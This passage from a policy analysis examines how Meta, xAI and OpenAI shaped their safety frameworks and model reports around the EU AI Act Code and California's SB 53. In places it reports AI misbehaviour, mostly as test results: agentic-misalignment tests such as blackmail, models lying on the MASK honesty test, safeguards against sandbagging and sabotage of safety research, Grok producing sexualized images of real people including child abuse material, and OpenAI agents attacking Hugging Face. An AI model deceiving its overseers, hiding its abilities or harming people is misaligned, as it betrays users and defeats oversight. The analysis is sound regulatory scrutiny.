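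The complaint makes more sense if Meta was worried about making specific promises that an official could check. Copyright may have been part of the worry, since the Code includes commitments not to train on pirated material and to respect creators' requests to leave their work out. But Meta refused the safety chapter too, which it could have signed alone, as xAI did. Refusing also carried little risk during the year without fines, and it supported the campaign to delay or weaken the Act.

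### Two safety frameworks

Meta already had a safety framework when it refused to sign the EU Code. It had published its *Frontier AI Framework* on February 3, 2025, two weeks after Trump began the federal retreat by revoking Biden's AI order. By publishing it, Meta kept its Seoul pledge, unlike Mistral.

Meta did not revise its framework for fourteen months, according to the change log in the second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Google revised its own soon after the EU's duties began. Meta's revision came on April 7, 2026, three months after California's SB 53 took effect and one day before the company released Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs.

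The revision made the framework stricter in some places and looser in others. A model used to count as dangerous if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and now counts if it would "substantially contribute" to one, which should cover more models. Meta also added loss of control as a risk, named the executives who decide on releases, and promised a public report with each major model. But it replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" for models at the critical level, and "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for models at the high level. Meta may now proceed at every level if it shows that its safeguards bring the risk down to "moderate or lower".

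SB 53 may explain part of the softening. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it (California Legislature, *California § 22757.12*, 2025). An unconditional promise to stop therefore became a legal risk, while a promise to proceed with adequate safeguards lets the company judge what is adequate.

The content test also points toward California, as a comparison of the three documents shows.

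| Point | EU Act and Code | California SB 53 | Meta's framework, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations, or high capability |
| Harmful manipulation | Compulsory risk | Not covered | Not covered |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Compulsory risk | Covered | Left for further research |
| Outside evaluators | Required as a rule | Firm must describe its use of them | "Where appropriate" |
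| Warnings from staff | No retaliation | Anonymous channel with monthly updates | Anonymous channel with regular updates, in development |

Where the Code and SB 53 differ, Meta's commitments mostly match SB 53. Meta's plan for staff warnings covers any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" arising from catastrophic risk, which is nearly the phrase in SB 53's whistleblower section. Meta also promises to give "relevant authorities" summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally, as SB 53 requires. The whistleblower wording is stronger evidence of SB 53's influence than shared phrasing about thresholds, because companies had no reason to invent it on their own.

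Neither Meta's framework nor its announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), mentions SB 53 or the EU Code, whereas Anthropic published a framework expressly to comply with SB 53. If Meta counted as a large frontier developer on January 1 and had no other document for California, it added some of the content SB 53 requires three months late. It may not have counted, because it may not have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations before Muse.

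Meta's definition of a frontier model goes further than California's law requires. It includes any model likely to be more capable in the dangerous areas than Meta's existing ones, however little computing went into it. That could matter soon, because Fortune (2026) reported Meta's claim that Muse Spark matched its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the computing. A company that wanted only to comply could have used the law's computing threshold alone, and more efficient training could then have put its models below it.

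### What Meta released and what it published

Meta had built its reputation on Llama, a family of models whose weights anyone could download, but it did not release the weights of Muse Spark. Zuckerberg promised that open models would follow, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

Regulation is an unlikely reason for the change, because the EU exempts some open models from paperwork, so closing a model tends to add duties. The risk of misuse is a better explanation. Under its own framework, Meta assumes that attackers will retrain any model whose weights it plans to release, which can remove the model's refusals. Meta found that Muse Spark without safeguards could substantially contribute to a chemical or biological catastrophe. Meta could reduce that risk with filters and account monitoring on its own servers, but neither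 would work on a downloaded copy. Meta also wanted to sell access to the model, which might have been reason enough to close it.

Meta promised a safety report with the model and published the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 28, twenty days after the launch. SB 53 requires the report no later than the release, so by that standard Meta was late unless an earlier version came out on launch day.

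Meta's next report, the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), was on time. It is dated July 9, when Meta began letting outside developers build the model into their own software through an application programming interface (API). Without safeguards, the model again reached the high-risk level for chemical and biological weapons, and Meta could no longer rule out that level for hacking. Its score on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, had risen from 65 to 93 percent. Meta said that its safeguards reduced both risks to moderate or lower. In one test of tricks for getting past a model's refusals, the tricks succeeded 0.5 percent of the time, down from 25 percent for the first Muse Spark and level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

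Meta's reports are as detailed as those of many signers, but Meta sets its own passing marks. Its framework gives a score of at most 50 percent as an example of an acceptable result on a test of agentic misalignment, which checks whether a model will act against the people it works for, for instance by blackmailing them. The first Muse Spark scored 47.7 percent, just under the limit, which Meta had published the day before the launch. Version 1.1 scored 1.1 percent, and the GPT and Claude models in the same comparison scored zero. Meta called the limit illustrative and open to revision, but it did not force any improvement, since even the company's weakest recent model could pass.

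Meta was about to let outsiders build their own agents on the model, and it wrote in the report that it had designed new safeguards for that purpose. This is a simpler explanation for the improvement between April and July than a response to Washington, where officials and Congress were becoming more active in those months.

Meta had planned to offer the API in April. It postponed the release several times and still had no date on June 3, according to Reuters reporting in the Miami Herald's *Mark Zuckerberg and Meta face first tough test after layoffs*. Open Source For You's *Muse Spark Delay Raises Questions Over Meta’s AI Monetisation Plans* attributed the delays to bugs and infrastructure. In mid-September, according to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg said that Meta had held back a Muse model over safety and security, and implied that the industry did not need a collective slowdown. If he meant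 the API, his explanation differs from the earlier one, although a delay can have several causes and the July report shows substantial security work. His claim would be stronger evidence if Meta had announced the reason at the time.

The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* reported his remark that month that AI is safest when many people have it. Meta had acted on that view in August, when it released the weights of Muse Glimmer. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reported his complaint that US restrictions helped foreign laboratories. So Meta's turn toward closed models was partial, and it does not seem to reflect new caution.

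Public criticism changed Meta's behavior faster than any regulator did. On July 7 Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator with a feature that could draw on people's public posts. Three days later it withdrew the feature after complaints from users and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, according to CMS's *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026). The dispute concerned privacy and likeness, so it is weak evidence of how Meta handles severe risks, but it shows that Meta gives way quickly when the consequences are immediate.

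### Did Meta leave Europe instead?

A company can also reduce its exposure by keeping products out of the EU, as Meta had done before. In 2024 it said it would withhold future multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Meta Withholds Models From Europe*. Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, reached Americans in the fall of 2023 but Europeans only in March 2025, when *Europe, Meet Your Newest Assistant* (Meta, 2025) announced a launch in 41 European countries, starting with text chat. The Decoder attributed the delay to Ireland's data protection regulator, which had asked Meta to postpone training on users' public posts.

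In both cases the obstacle was privacy law. Meta was already returning to Europe when it refused the Code, and it did not withdraw when the AI Act's duties began. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), written for EU regulators and the public, gives April 8, 2026 as the date Meta placed Muse Spark on the EU market, the same day as the American launch. For Muse Image it gives July 7, also the launch day. These dates mean Meta accepts that the Act covers both models, though they do not prove that Europeans got every feature. Meta launched its Muse personal agent only in the United States in September, according to NDTV (2026), but that excluded the rest of the world as well as Europe.

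The summary is also the clearest evidence of what Meta has shown the EU. It follows the Commission's mandatory template, in which Meta answers "No" when asked whether it has signed the Code. Some answers give little detail. When asked which websites its crawlers visited most, for example, Meta links to a general page about its crawlers. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* project graded the summary C for transparency and D+ for usefulness, the same grades it gave most of Anthropic's summaries.

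Meta did better than the signers in one respect. The researchers listed 46 models that appeared to need a summary and had none. Fourteen were Google's, six Anthropic's and four OpenAI's, but none was Meta's. Meta had released far fewer new models, so it had fewer chances to miss a summary. Even so, Meta did not ignore the duty after refusing to sign, while Google and OpenAI fell behind on it despite signing.

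The Muse Spark summary is a second version, dated July 8, the day before Meta released version 1.1 and nearly a month before the Commission could impose fines. The timing could reflect preparation for enforcement, but it could also reflect an update to match the new release, and the summary includes data collected up to June.

### Whether the signature matters

Signing the Code seems to add little to what a company publishes. Meta publishes a framework and long safety reports, as the leading signers do, and fills in the same EU form about as badly. Most of the resemblance on severe risks probably comes from California law and from companies copying one another. The resemblance is weaker evidence that Meta is following the EU Act without the Code, because Meta's framework leaves out what the EU in particular asks for, most obviously harmful manipulation. However, OpenAI signed the Code without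 that category in its own framework.

Signing the Code could still make a large difference that the public can't see, because signers send their fullest documents only to the AI Office. If Meta wrote the comparison with the Code that the Commission suggests to non-signers, and the AI Office accepted it, Meta would be meeting the EU's standard without signing. Signing would have mattered if the AI Office instead found large gaps that signers did not have.

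Meta's next revisions could also provide evidence. If it adds manipulation to the risks it covers, or starts requiring outside evaluators, soon after the Commission's first requests for information in August 2026, European enforcement is the most likely cause, since neither California nor New York requires developers to cover manipulation. A change only in Meta's European products would be stronger evidence.

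A federal law that displaced SB 53 without replacing its duties could provide the clearest test of California's influence, because Meta would then be free to drop its internal-use summaries and staff reporting channel. If Meta did so, that would suggest the state law had kept them in place, especially if Google and OpenAI, which the Code would still bind, kept theirs.

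## xAI: the firm that signed one chapter

Meta refused to sign the EU Code but still published about as much on severe risks as the firms that signed it. xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, signed the Code's safety chapter when it had no finished safety framework.

### The choice of July 2025

xAI announced its decision on July 31, 2025, two days before the Act's duties began. The European Commission had asked existing providers to sign before August 1, so xAI left it to the last day. The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) quotes the company as saying that it "supports AI safety" and would sign the Safety and Security chapter. xAI called other requirements in the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach. It must therefore show that it complies on transparency and copyright by what the European Commission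 calls "alternative adequate means".

The choice was odd if xAI only wanted to save effort, because the safety chapter requires much more work than the other two. But companies that sign that chapter judge their own risks and report on them mostly in confidence. Companies that sign the copyright chapter make promises to outsiders, who can check whether a crawler ignored their website's instructions and may sue if it did. xAI trains Grok partly on public internet data, so it had something to lose by signing. Article 55 of the Act also imposed safety obligations on xAI whether or not it signed, and nobody could fine it for the first year.

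### Grok 4 and its late documents

Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that xAI had joined the Seoul pledge, which had a deadline of February 2025. On February 10, xAI (2025) produced a draft framework that left the limits on dangerous capabilities to a future version. For a practical virology test on which experts averaged 22.1 percent, the draft gave the limit as "X%", with 15 percent as an example. The final version came out on August 20, six months after the deadline.

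In between, xAI released Grok 4. Microsoft's product page for the model, *Grok 4*, gives the release date as July 9. xAI published no system card with the model, and Nolan reported the omission eight days later. The company claimed to have run internal evaluations but did not reply to her.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) followed on August 20, six weeks after the release, and it contained news that the public could have used in July. xAI described the model's expert-level biology as the area of highest concern. With safeguards removed, Grok 4 scored 60 percent on the text portion of the same virology test, nearly three times the experts' average. xAI had added filters that block detailed help with the critical steps toward a biological or chemical weapon. It gave no date for switching them on, so outsiders cannot tell whether they protected the model during its first six weeks.

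The final framework, which xAI (2025) published on the same day as the card, allowed Grok's release if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It set no limit on the virology score. This change is defensible, since a knowledgeable model that reliably refuses is less dangerous to the public than its test scores suggest. But refusals offer less protection if someone steals the model or finds a way around them.

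The other limit dealt with loss of control, and it was very weak. It relied on MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that compares a model's answers when it has a reason to lie with the beliefs it states in a neutral setting. xAI would release a model only if it lied in fewer than half of the cases. Grok 4 lied in 43 percent, and xAI published the score and the limit on the same day, so the limit could not have stopped anything. Meta later set a similar limit on misbehavior by agents, and its own model only just passed. ailabwatch argued in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment and that the framework reduces risk very little.

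Outside testing also produced less favorable results than the card. xAI reported that Grok 4 answered at most 1 percent of harmful requests, even when users tried to trick it into answering. Microsoft tested the model and found it less aligned than other models it sold directly, with lower scores on safety and on resistance to such tricks. The two companies may have tested different setups, because xAI relied heavily on a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company adds to every conversation.

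### The EU date or the criticism?

The August documents came about three weeks after xAI signed and about five weeks after Nolan's article, so the dates alone don't show which event prompted them. Their content suggests that signing the Code was not the main reason. The framework never mentions the EU or the Code, and it omits harmful manipulation, a risk the Code requires signatories to cover. The card mentions the EU only to say that xAI's results covered the versions available to customers, "including in the EU".

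The law did not yet require a model card for Grok 4 either. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says the rules covered new models released from August 2, and xAI had released Grok 4 in July. The Code requires at most a public summary even for a new model. Public criticism is therefore the better explanation for the card. The framework is harder to attribute, because xAI had just promised the Commission a written framework and could hardly continue with a draft with many blanks.

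xAI did improve its timing afterward. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated September 19, reports that the company tested the model before release, and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) came out on release day, November 17. At that point nobody could fine xAI under the AI Act, and California's law had not taken effect. A firm that feared only penalties could have gone on publishing late.

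### Frameworks written to legal dates

xAI's later frameworks follow the law much more closely than its first final one. xAI (2025) dated its next version December 31, the day before California's SB 53 took effect, and wrote in it that the framework complies with that law. Another version (xAI, 2026) took effect on June 30, 2026, a month before the Commission gained its power to fine. In that version, xAI credits the Code in footnotes and follows the order of its safety chapter, from identifying risks to analyzing them and deciding whether they are acceptable.

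| Point | August 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Malicious use and loss of control | The Code's four compulsory risks, including harmful manipulation |
| Numerical limits for release | Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions answered; lies in fewer than half of MASK cases | None |
| Release rule | Benefits may outweigh the risk that a benchmark shows | Release only if xAI judges the risks acceptable |
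| Thieves considered | Motivated attackers who are not states | Also insiders and state-sponsored attackers |
| Full risk assessment | No fixed interval | At least once a year |
| Incident reports | xAI "may" notify law enforcement | xAI will report to authorities by the legal deadline |

This is the clearest sign of EU influence on any published framework discussed so far. xAI cited the Code, whereas Google did not credit the EU when it added manipulation to its framework. The timing and content fit the threat explanation. It is less clear that safety improved. The new framework covers more risks and has a stricter release rule, but the public can no longer check that rule against a number. The unredacted copy for the AI Office may contain limits that the public version lacks.

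The missing numbers matter for the next model. In July 2026 the company, by then trading as SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5, trained with the makers of the code editor Cursor. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) describes the model's knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry as "solid but sub-threshold", without giving the threshold. On one multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, Grok 4.5 scored 90.9 percent, compared with 87 percent for Grok 4 through xAI's developer interface. A year earlier, xAI had called biology the area of highest concern for Grok 4.

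SpaceXAI also downgraded its honesty limit, calling the test result "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". Grok 4.5 lied in 0.67 percent of cases on a version of MASK that no longer counts obvious role-play as lying, so the figure is not comparable with Grok 4's 43 percent. The model could apparently have met the limit easily, which suggests that the company gave it up to avoid binding itself in future, not to hide a failure. Meta had softened its own framework that April, and both firms may have wanted to limit their legal risk under SB 53.

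### Grok 4.5 reaches Europe late

Grok 4.5 launched on July 8 but was not available in the EU, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Star's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks* (2026) reported that the company expected to offer it there in mid-July. The model card is dated July 14, six days after the American launch. Like Meta's first Muse Spark report, the card was late under California's law unless the company had posted an earlier version, though it may have been on time for the EU.

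cloudmagazin (2026) attributed the European delay to the AI Act's requirements for the most capable models, though the company gave no detailed reason. The explanation is plausible, but earlier experience is a reason for caution. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed releases, but its data end before the Commission could enforce the general-purpose rules.

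If the Act did cause the delay, the effect was short. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), updated for Grok 4.6, gives August 12 as the date Grok 4.6 entered the EU market. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has the same date. xAI therefore filled in the EU's training-data form for a model it had just released, although it had refused to sign the transparency and copyright chapters. The Commission had gained the power to issue fines ten days before the release.

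The Grok 4.6 card appeared on time, but five days later xAI corrected its results on four tests, including those for hacking, self-harm and honesty. The stated primary purpose of both cards is to detail the model's capabilities, and their safety results come after long sections on coding and office work. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* links to that model's card, which covers capabilities and safeguards.

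### The Grok images and the Digital Services Act

The worst public failure of Grok's safeguards fell outside the chapter that xAI signed. On December 31, 2025, after Musk shared a Grok-made image of himself in a bikini, users of his social network X began asking Grok to undress real people in photographs. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that at least 23,000 images amounted to child sexual abuse material. X restricted the feature on January 8.

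The Commission opened proceedings against X in late January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026), the Commission is mainly examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its service, and whether X sent it a risk report before introducing features that could greatly change those risks.

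The AI Act was of little use here because the Commission could not yet issue fines under its general-purpose rules, and sexualized images are not among the safety chapter's four compulsory risks. The EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect only in December 2026. The Digital Services Act was already enforceable, and the Commission had fined X €120 million under it on December 5, 2025, over paid verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data.

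That fine did not make X cautious enough to prevent the flood of images less than four weeks later. X also restricted the feature before the Commission opened its case, so it was probably responding at first to the outcry or to fear of what regulators might do. The Commission has been slow to turn that threat into a penalty. In July 2026 it approved X's plan for correcting breaches of the same law, as MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reported, but there is no sign that the plan settled the Grok case. In December Vergnolle was still describing the investigation as a test of the law.

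### xAI's account of its practice

xAI explains its approach as precise safeguards that leave ordinary users alone. Its August 2025 framework describes filters aimed at five critical steps toward a biological or chemical weapon, from planning to laboratory methods, which it identified with specialists at SecureBio, RAND and other organizations. It tests how often Grok refuses, publishes the system prompts of its consumer products, and says that independent testers found Grok 4 weaker than a human professional at complete cyberattacks. The Grok 4.5 card adds that the company does not restrict legitimate uses. Refusing too much is a real cost, and a narrow filter against weapons work may protect the public better than a broad one that users constantly try to evade.

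xAI also presents Grok's place on X as a safety measure. In the framework it claims to watch public conversations with Grok, "observing and rapidly responding" to risks. The images were a direct test of that claim. They appeared in public, on a platform under the same owner, and the restriction took more than a week. xAI had also listed filters against requests for child sexual abuse material in its Grok 4.1 card six weeks earlier. Those filters may have covered only text, but in that case the card gave a poor idea of how safe the product was. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), although its concern was children and not catastrophic harm.

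### What the signature is worth as evidence

Outside graders have rated xAI's safety work low, yet it signed the safety chapter. A signature is informative only if careful firms are much more likely to sign than careless ones, and a firm risks little by signing in a year without fines. If, to use invented numbers, 90 percent of careful firms and 80 percent of careless ones would sign, an observer who thought a firm equally likely to be careful or careless should raise the chance that it is careful only from 50 to 53 percent after seeing it sign. Meta's refusal is weak evidence of neglect for the same reason.

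The signature may still have changed xAI's later conduct. It committed the company to a list of duties that the AI Office could enforce from August 2026, and xAI rebuilt its framework around that list just before then. Meta, which had not signed, faced the same date but left manipulation out of its framework. The difference suggests that signing affects what a firm writes, at least once enforcement is near. xAI's published documents do not show whether it also tests more thoroughly or holds back risky releases.

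xAI's attitude to state law was similarly selective. It declared that it complied with SB 53, but it sued over Colorado's AI law, which the state then weakened. SB 53 and the EU's safety chapter both let a developer write its own framework and then hold it to the result. Colorado's original law and the EU's copyright chapter gave outsiders more of a claim on how the company behaves. Two acceptances and two refusals are too few to prove a rule, but they fit a firm that accepts regulation most readily where it can set the standard itself.

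## California's SB 53: what firms published once the law applied

xAI was one of several firms that wrote a safety framework specifically to satisfy SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The law is therefore a good place to apply the content test.

### What the law requires

SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, which the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Hacking therefore counts only when the model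 acts more or less alone. If a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a bank, the definition doesn't cover it, whatever the damage.

Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers. Each must publish and comply with a framework covering ten topics, including its danger thresholds and its security against theft. It must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

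A developer must also publish a report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. A large developer's report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card counts as a report, so firms that already published good ones could continue doing so. The developer may remove trade secrets and security details, but it must describe the kind of information removed and keep the full text for five years.

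Release reports do not cover models that a company uses only internally. For those models, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. The law defines these incidents narrowly, which became a problem during the 2026 break-ins.

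The law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a serious danger or a breach of SB 53 to the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel and send the employee monthly updates on their response. If a case reaches court and the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Employees in other roles do not get these protections, though California's general whistleblower law still applies to them.

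SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban covers statements about compliance with their own frameworks as well. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that publishes no release report breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause.

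SB 53 sets no test that a model must pass and no maximum level of risk. Each company picks its own thresholds and is accountable to the state if it ignores them. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described this as a flexible framework that companies fill in as they establish best practices. The approach suits a field where companies know more than officials and detailed rules could soon be outdated, but it gives the state little to enforce against a company that promises little. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts let the attorney general adjust the law's scope by rewriting its definitions through regulation, but under the final version the Department of Technology recommends changes and the legislature decides.

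SB 53 is a much narrower successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. After the veto, he asked a working group of academics and industry experts for a better plan. A California Assembly committee analysis called the new bill "very light-touch". Three advocacy groups sponsored it and Anthropic (2025) endorsed it, while OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*.

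### What the firms wrote for it

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, thirteen days before the law took effect. It was the first major AI company to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). xAI's version followed on December 31, Meta's revised framework on April 7, 2026, and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework on May 28. Anthropic had endorsed the bill, while Meta and OpenAI, the last two to publish, had lobbied against it. The order may mean little, because both already had older frameworks that they could have relied on in the meantime.

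OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as both its framework under the California law and the public summary of the framework it must keep under the EU Code. The table compares the document with the ten topics in the California statute.

| Topic in SB 53 | OpenAI's document, May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Standards and best practices | Cites the international standard ISO 42001, the US government's NIST risk framework and a proposal by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models |
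| Danger thresholds | Three tiers each for hacking, for weapons and for loss of control, the last mostly "exploratory" |
| Safeguards | No release if the remaining risk is unacceptable; no particular safeguard for a particular tier |
| Review before release or extensive internal use | OpenAI records why it accepts the risk, with advice from an internal safety group |
| Outside assessors | OpenAI "may" consult them |
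| Updates | Assessment at least every 12 months; material changes and reasons published within 30 days |
| Security of model weights | Encryption, approval by several people, access logs, staff screening |
| Critical safety incidents | Internal response plan; reports to authorities by the legal deadline |
| Internal governance | Names the responsible OpenAI companies and the board committee that receives material updates |
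| Risk from internal use | Covers internal models "in some cases", for the risk that they get around oversight |

OpenAI covers all ten topics, some in little detail. In places it copies the statute's wording. Its definition of severe harm uses the law's figure of $1 billion in damage, and its definition of loss of control repeats the law's list of "murder, assault, extortion, or theft". The law's threshold of 50 people includes serious injuries as well as deaths, while OpenAI mentions only deaths, though it presents these as examples.

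OpenAI's two weakest entries concern outside assessors and internal use. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it approaches each topic, so a company can probably satisfy the law by writing that it may consult outsiders. A company that promised to have outsiders test every major model would take on a duty the law does not impose.

Some of what OpenAI included goes beyond California's list, and most of the extra material comes from the EU. The document covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from its voluntary Preparedness Framework, but only lightly. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory", sets no tiers, and prefers to watch for manipulation after release. Its hacking tiers also go further than California does, because they include help to human attackers. But OpenAI already tracked hacking in its voluntary framework, so neither law is needed to explain that.

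Anthropic's framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control, according to the company's announcement. Sabotage fits the statute's last topic, models that get around oversight. Anthropic wrote that much of the document evolved from practices it had followed for years. It did not list manipulation among the risks, but it signed the EU Code, so it may cover manipulation in what it sends to EU regulators.

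Google's September 2025 revision is weak evidence of SB 53's influence, because its most prominent addition, manipulation, is not on California's list of risks. Meta's staff channel and internal-use summaries are better evidence.

The fact that firms' published frameworks cover the same topics as the law is little evidence on its own that the law changed what they published, because the law followed the leading firms' practice. The legislature called published frameworks an established industry practice in the law's findings, and complained that not all developers reported consistently. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, found that the most demanding state bills had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

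The best test of SB 53's effect would be the duties that companies had less reason to take on voluntarily, such as summarizing the risks from internal use of their models, but these summaries are confidential. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on critical safety incidents, without naming the companies, but the law requires no public report on the summaries. Outsiders therefore have no good way to find out whether SB 53 has led a company to assess its internal models much more carefully.

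### Separate documents for the law

Before SB 53, Anthropic had one main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It now also has the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses for SB 53 and other legal requirements. It keeps the older policy as a voluntary statement of what it believes best practice should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law. OpenAI made the same division in May. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks, and that a new document applied the relevant parts of it. OpenAI's lawyers oversee changes to the new document.

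The split matters because SB 53 lets the attorney general sue a large developer that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework". If that phrase means only the document a company writes for the law, the state cannot use this provision to enforce promises the company makes elsewhere.

Anthropic argued that the law sets a minimum standard. By making transparency practices mandatory, it wrote, SB 53 "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". Before 2026, a company could have stopped publishing system cards without legal penalty. A delay like xAI's with the Grok 4 card would now violate the law. A company that weakens its SB 53 framework must also publish its reasons, which critics can then challenge. However, Meta's first Muse Spark report and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 card both appear to have missed the publication deadline.

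The opposing view is that the law encourages companies to put their best promises in voluntary policies, where it can't enforce them. Suppose a developer releases eight models a year, promises that outsiders will test each one, and has a 1 in 10 chance of missing the promise on any release. It should expect 0.8 violations a year, or at most $800,000 in fines. That is a small sum for a firm with billions in revenue, but moving the promise to a voluntary policy has almost no downside for the firm, so even a small expected fine is a reason to do it. The firm has a stronger reason if it also expects a lawsuit, because the bad publicity and disclosed documents would hurt it much more than the fine.

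SB 53 partly covers the voluntary documents, because its ban on misleading statements applies to anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever it says it. If OpenAI claimed to follow its Preparedness Framework while ignoring it, the attorney general could sue over the claim. But the ban would not stop a company from openly dropping a voluntary promise, and the law does not require the company to give notice or reasons. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its voluntary policy, for example, did not in itself change its SB 53 framework.

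The law seems to do more to keep companies publishing than to keep their promises strong. It may also have made the voluntary policies easier to keep, since a company can be ambitious in a document it does not present as binding. Anthropic and OpenAI could have withdrawn their voluntary policies once they had the legally required ones, and a company that cared only about penalties would have had some reason to. Neither did, which is modest evidence that legal threat was not their only motive.

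### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

An early dispute over SB 53 showed how hard it can be to tell whether a company has broken its own rules. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that OpenAI treated as highly capable at hacking. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of violating SB 53.

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to keep them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards. If so, OpenAI violated SB 53, which requires developers to comply with their own frameworks.

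OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to the safety report it had released with the model, where it had said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

OpenAI's reply is plausible, because a model that can hack but cannot act alone for long has less opportunity to turn against its developer. It would be more convincing if OpenAI had clarified the framework before it had a model to release. If the explanation in the safety report materially changed what the framework required, SB 53 obliged OpenAI to publish a modified framework and a justification. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) that the model could take on "long-running tasks" involving research and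 tool use. Such tasks may not amount to long-range autonomy, but a court would want to know where OpenAI drew the line.

Ambiguity is also a weaker defense under SB 53 than it may appear, because the good-faith exemption covers misleading statements but not a failure to comply with the framework. A court would therefore have to decide what the framework required. The Midas Project could not bring that question to court, because only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Reporters who covered the attorney general's later suit against OpenAI did not mention the complaint.

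OpenAI's May document would make the same complaint harder to bring, because in it OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards without tying any of them to a particular hacking tier. A watchdog would now have to rely on the Preparedness Framework, which is not the document OpenAI designates for SB 53. OpenAI may not have intended this, since it also needed a public summary for the EU. Still, this is the best evidence so far that separating the documents can leave a specific promise outside the law's coverage.

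### The attorney general's suit under older laws

In the law's first year, California's most prominent action against a frontier developer relied on older law. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. In its announcement, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), his office said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws in general.

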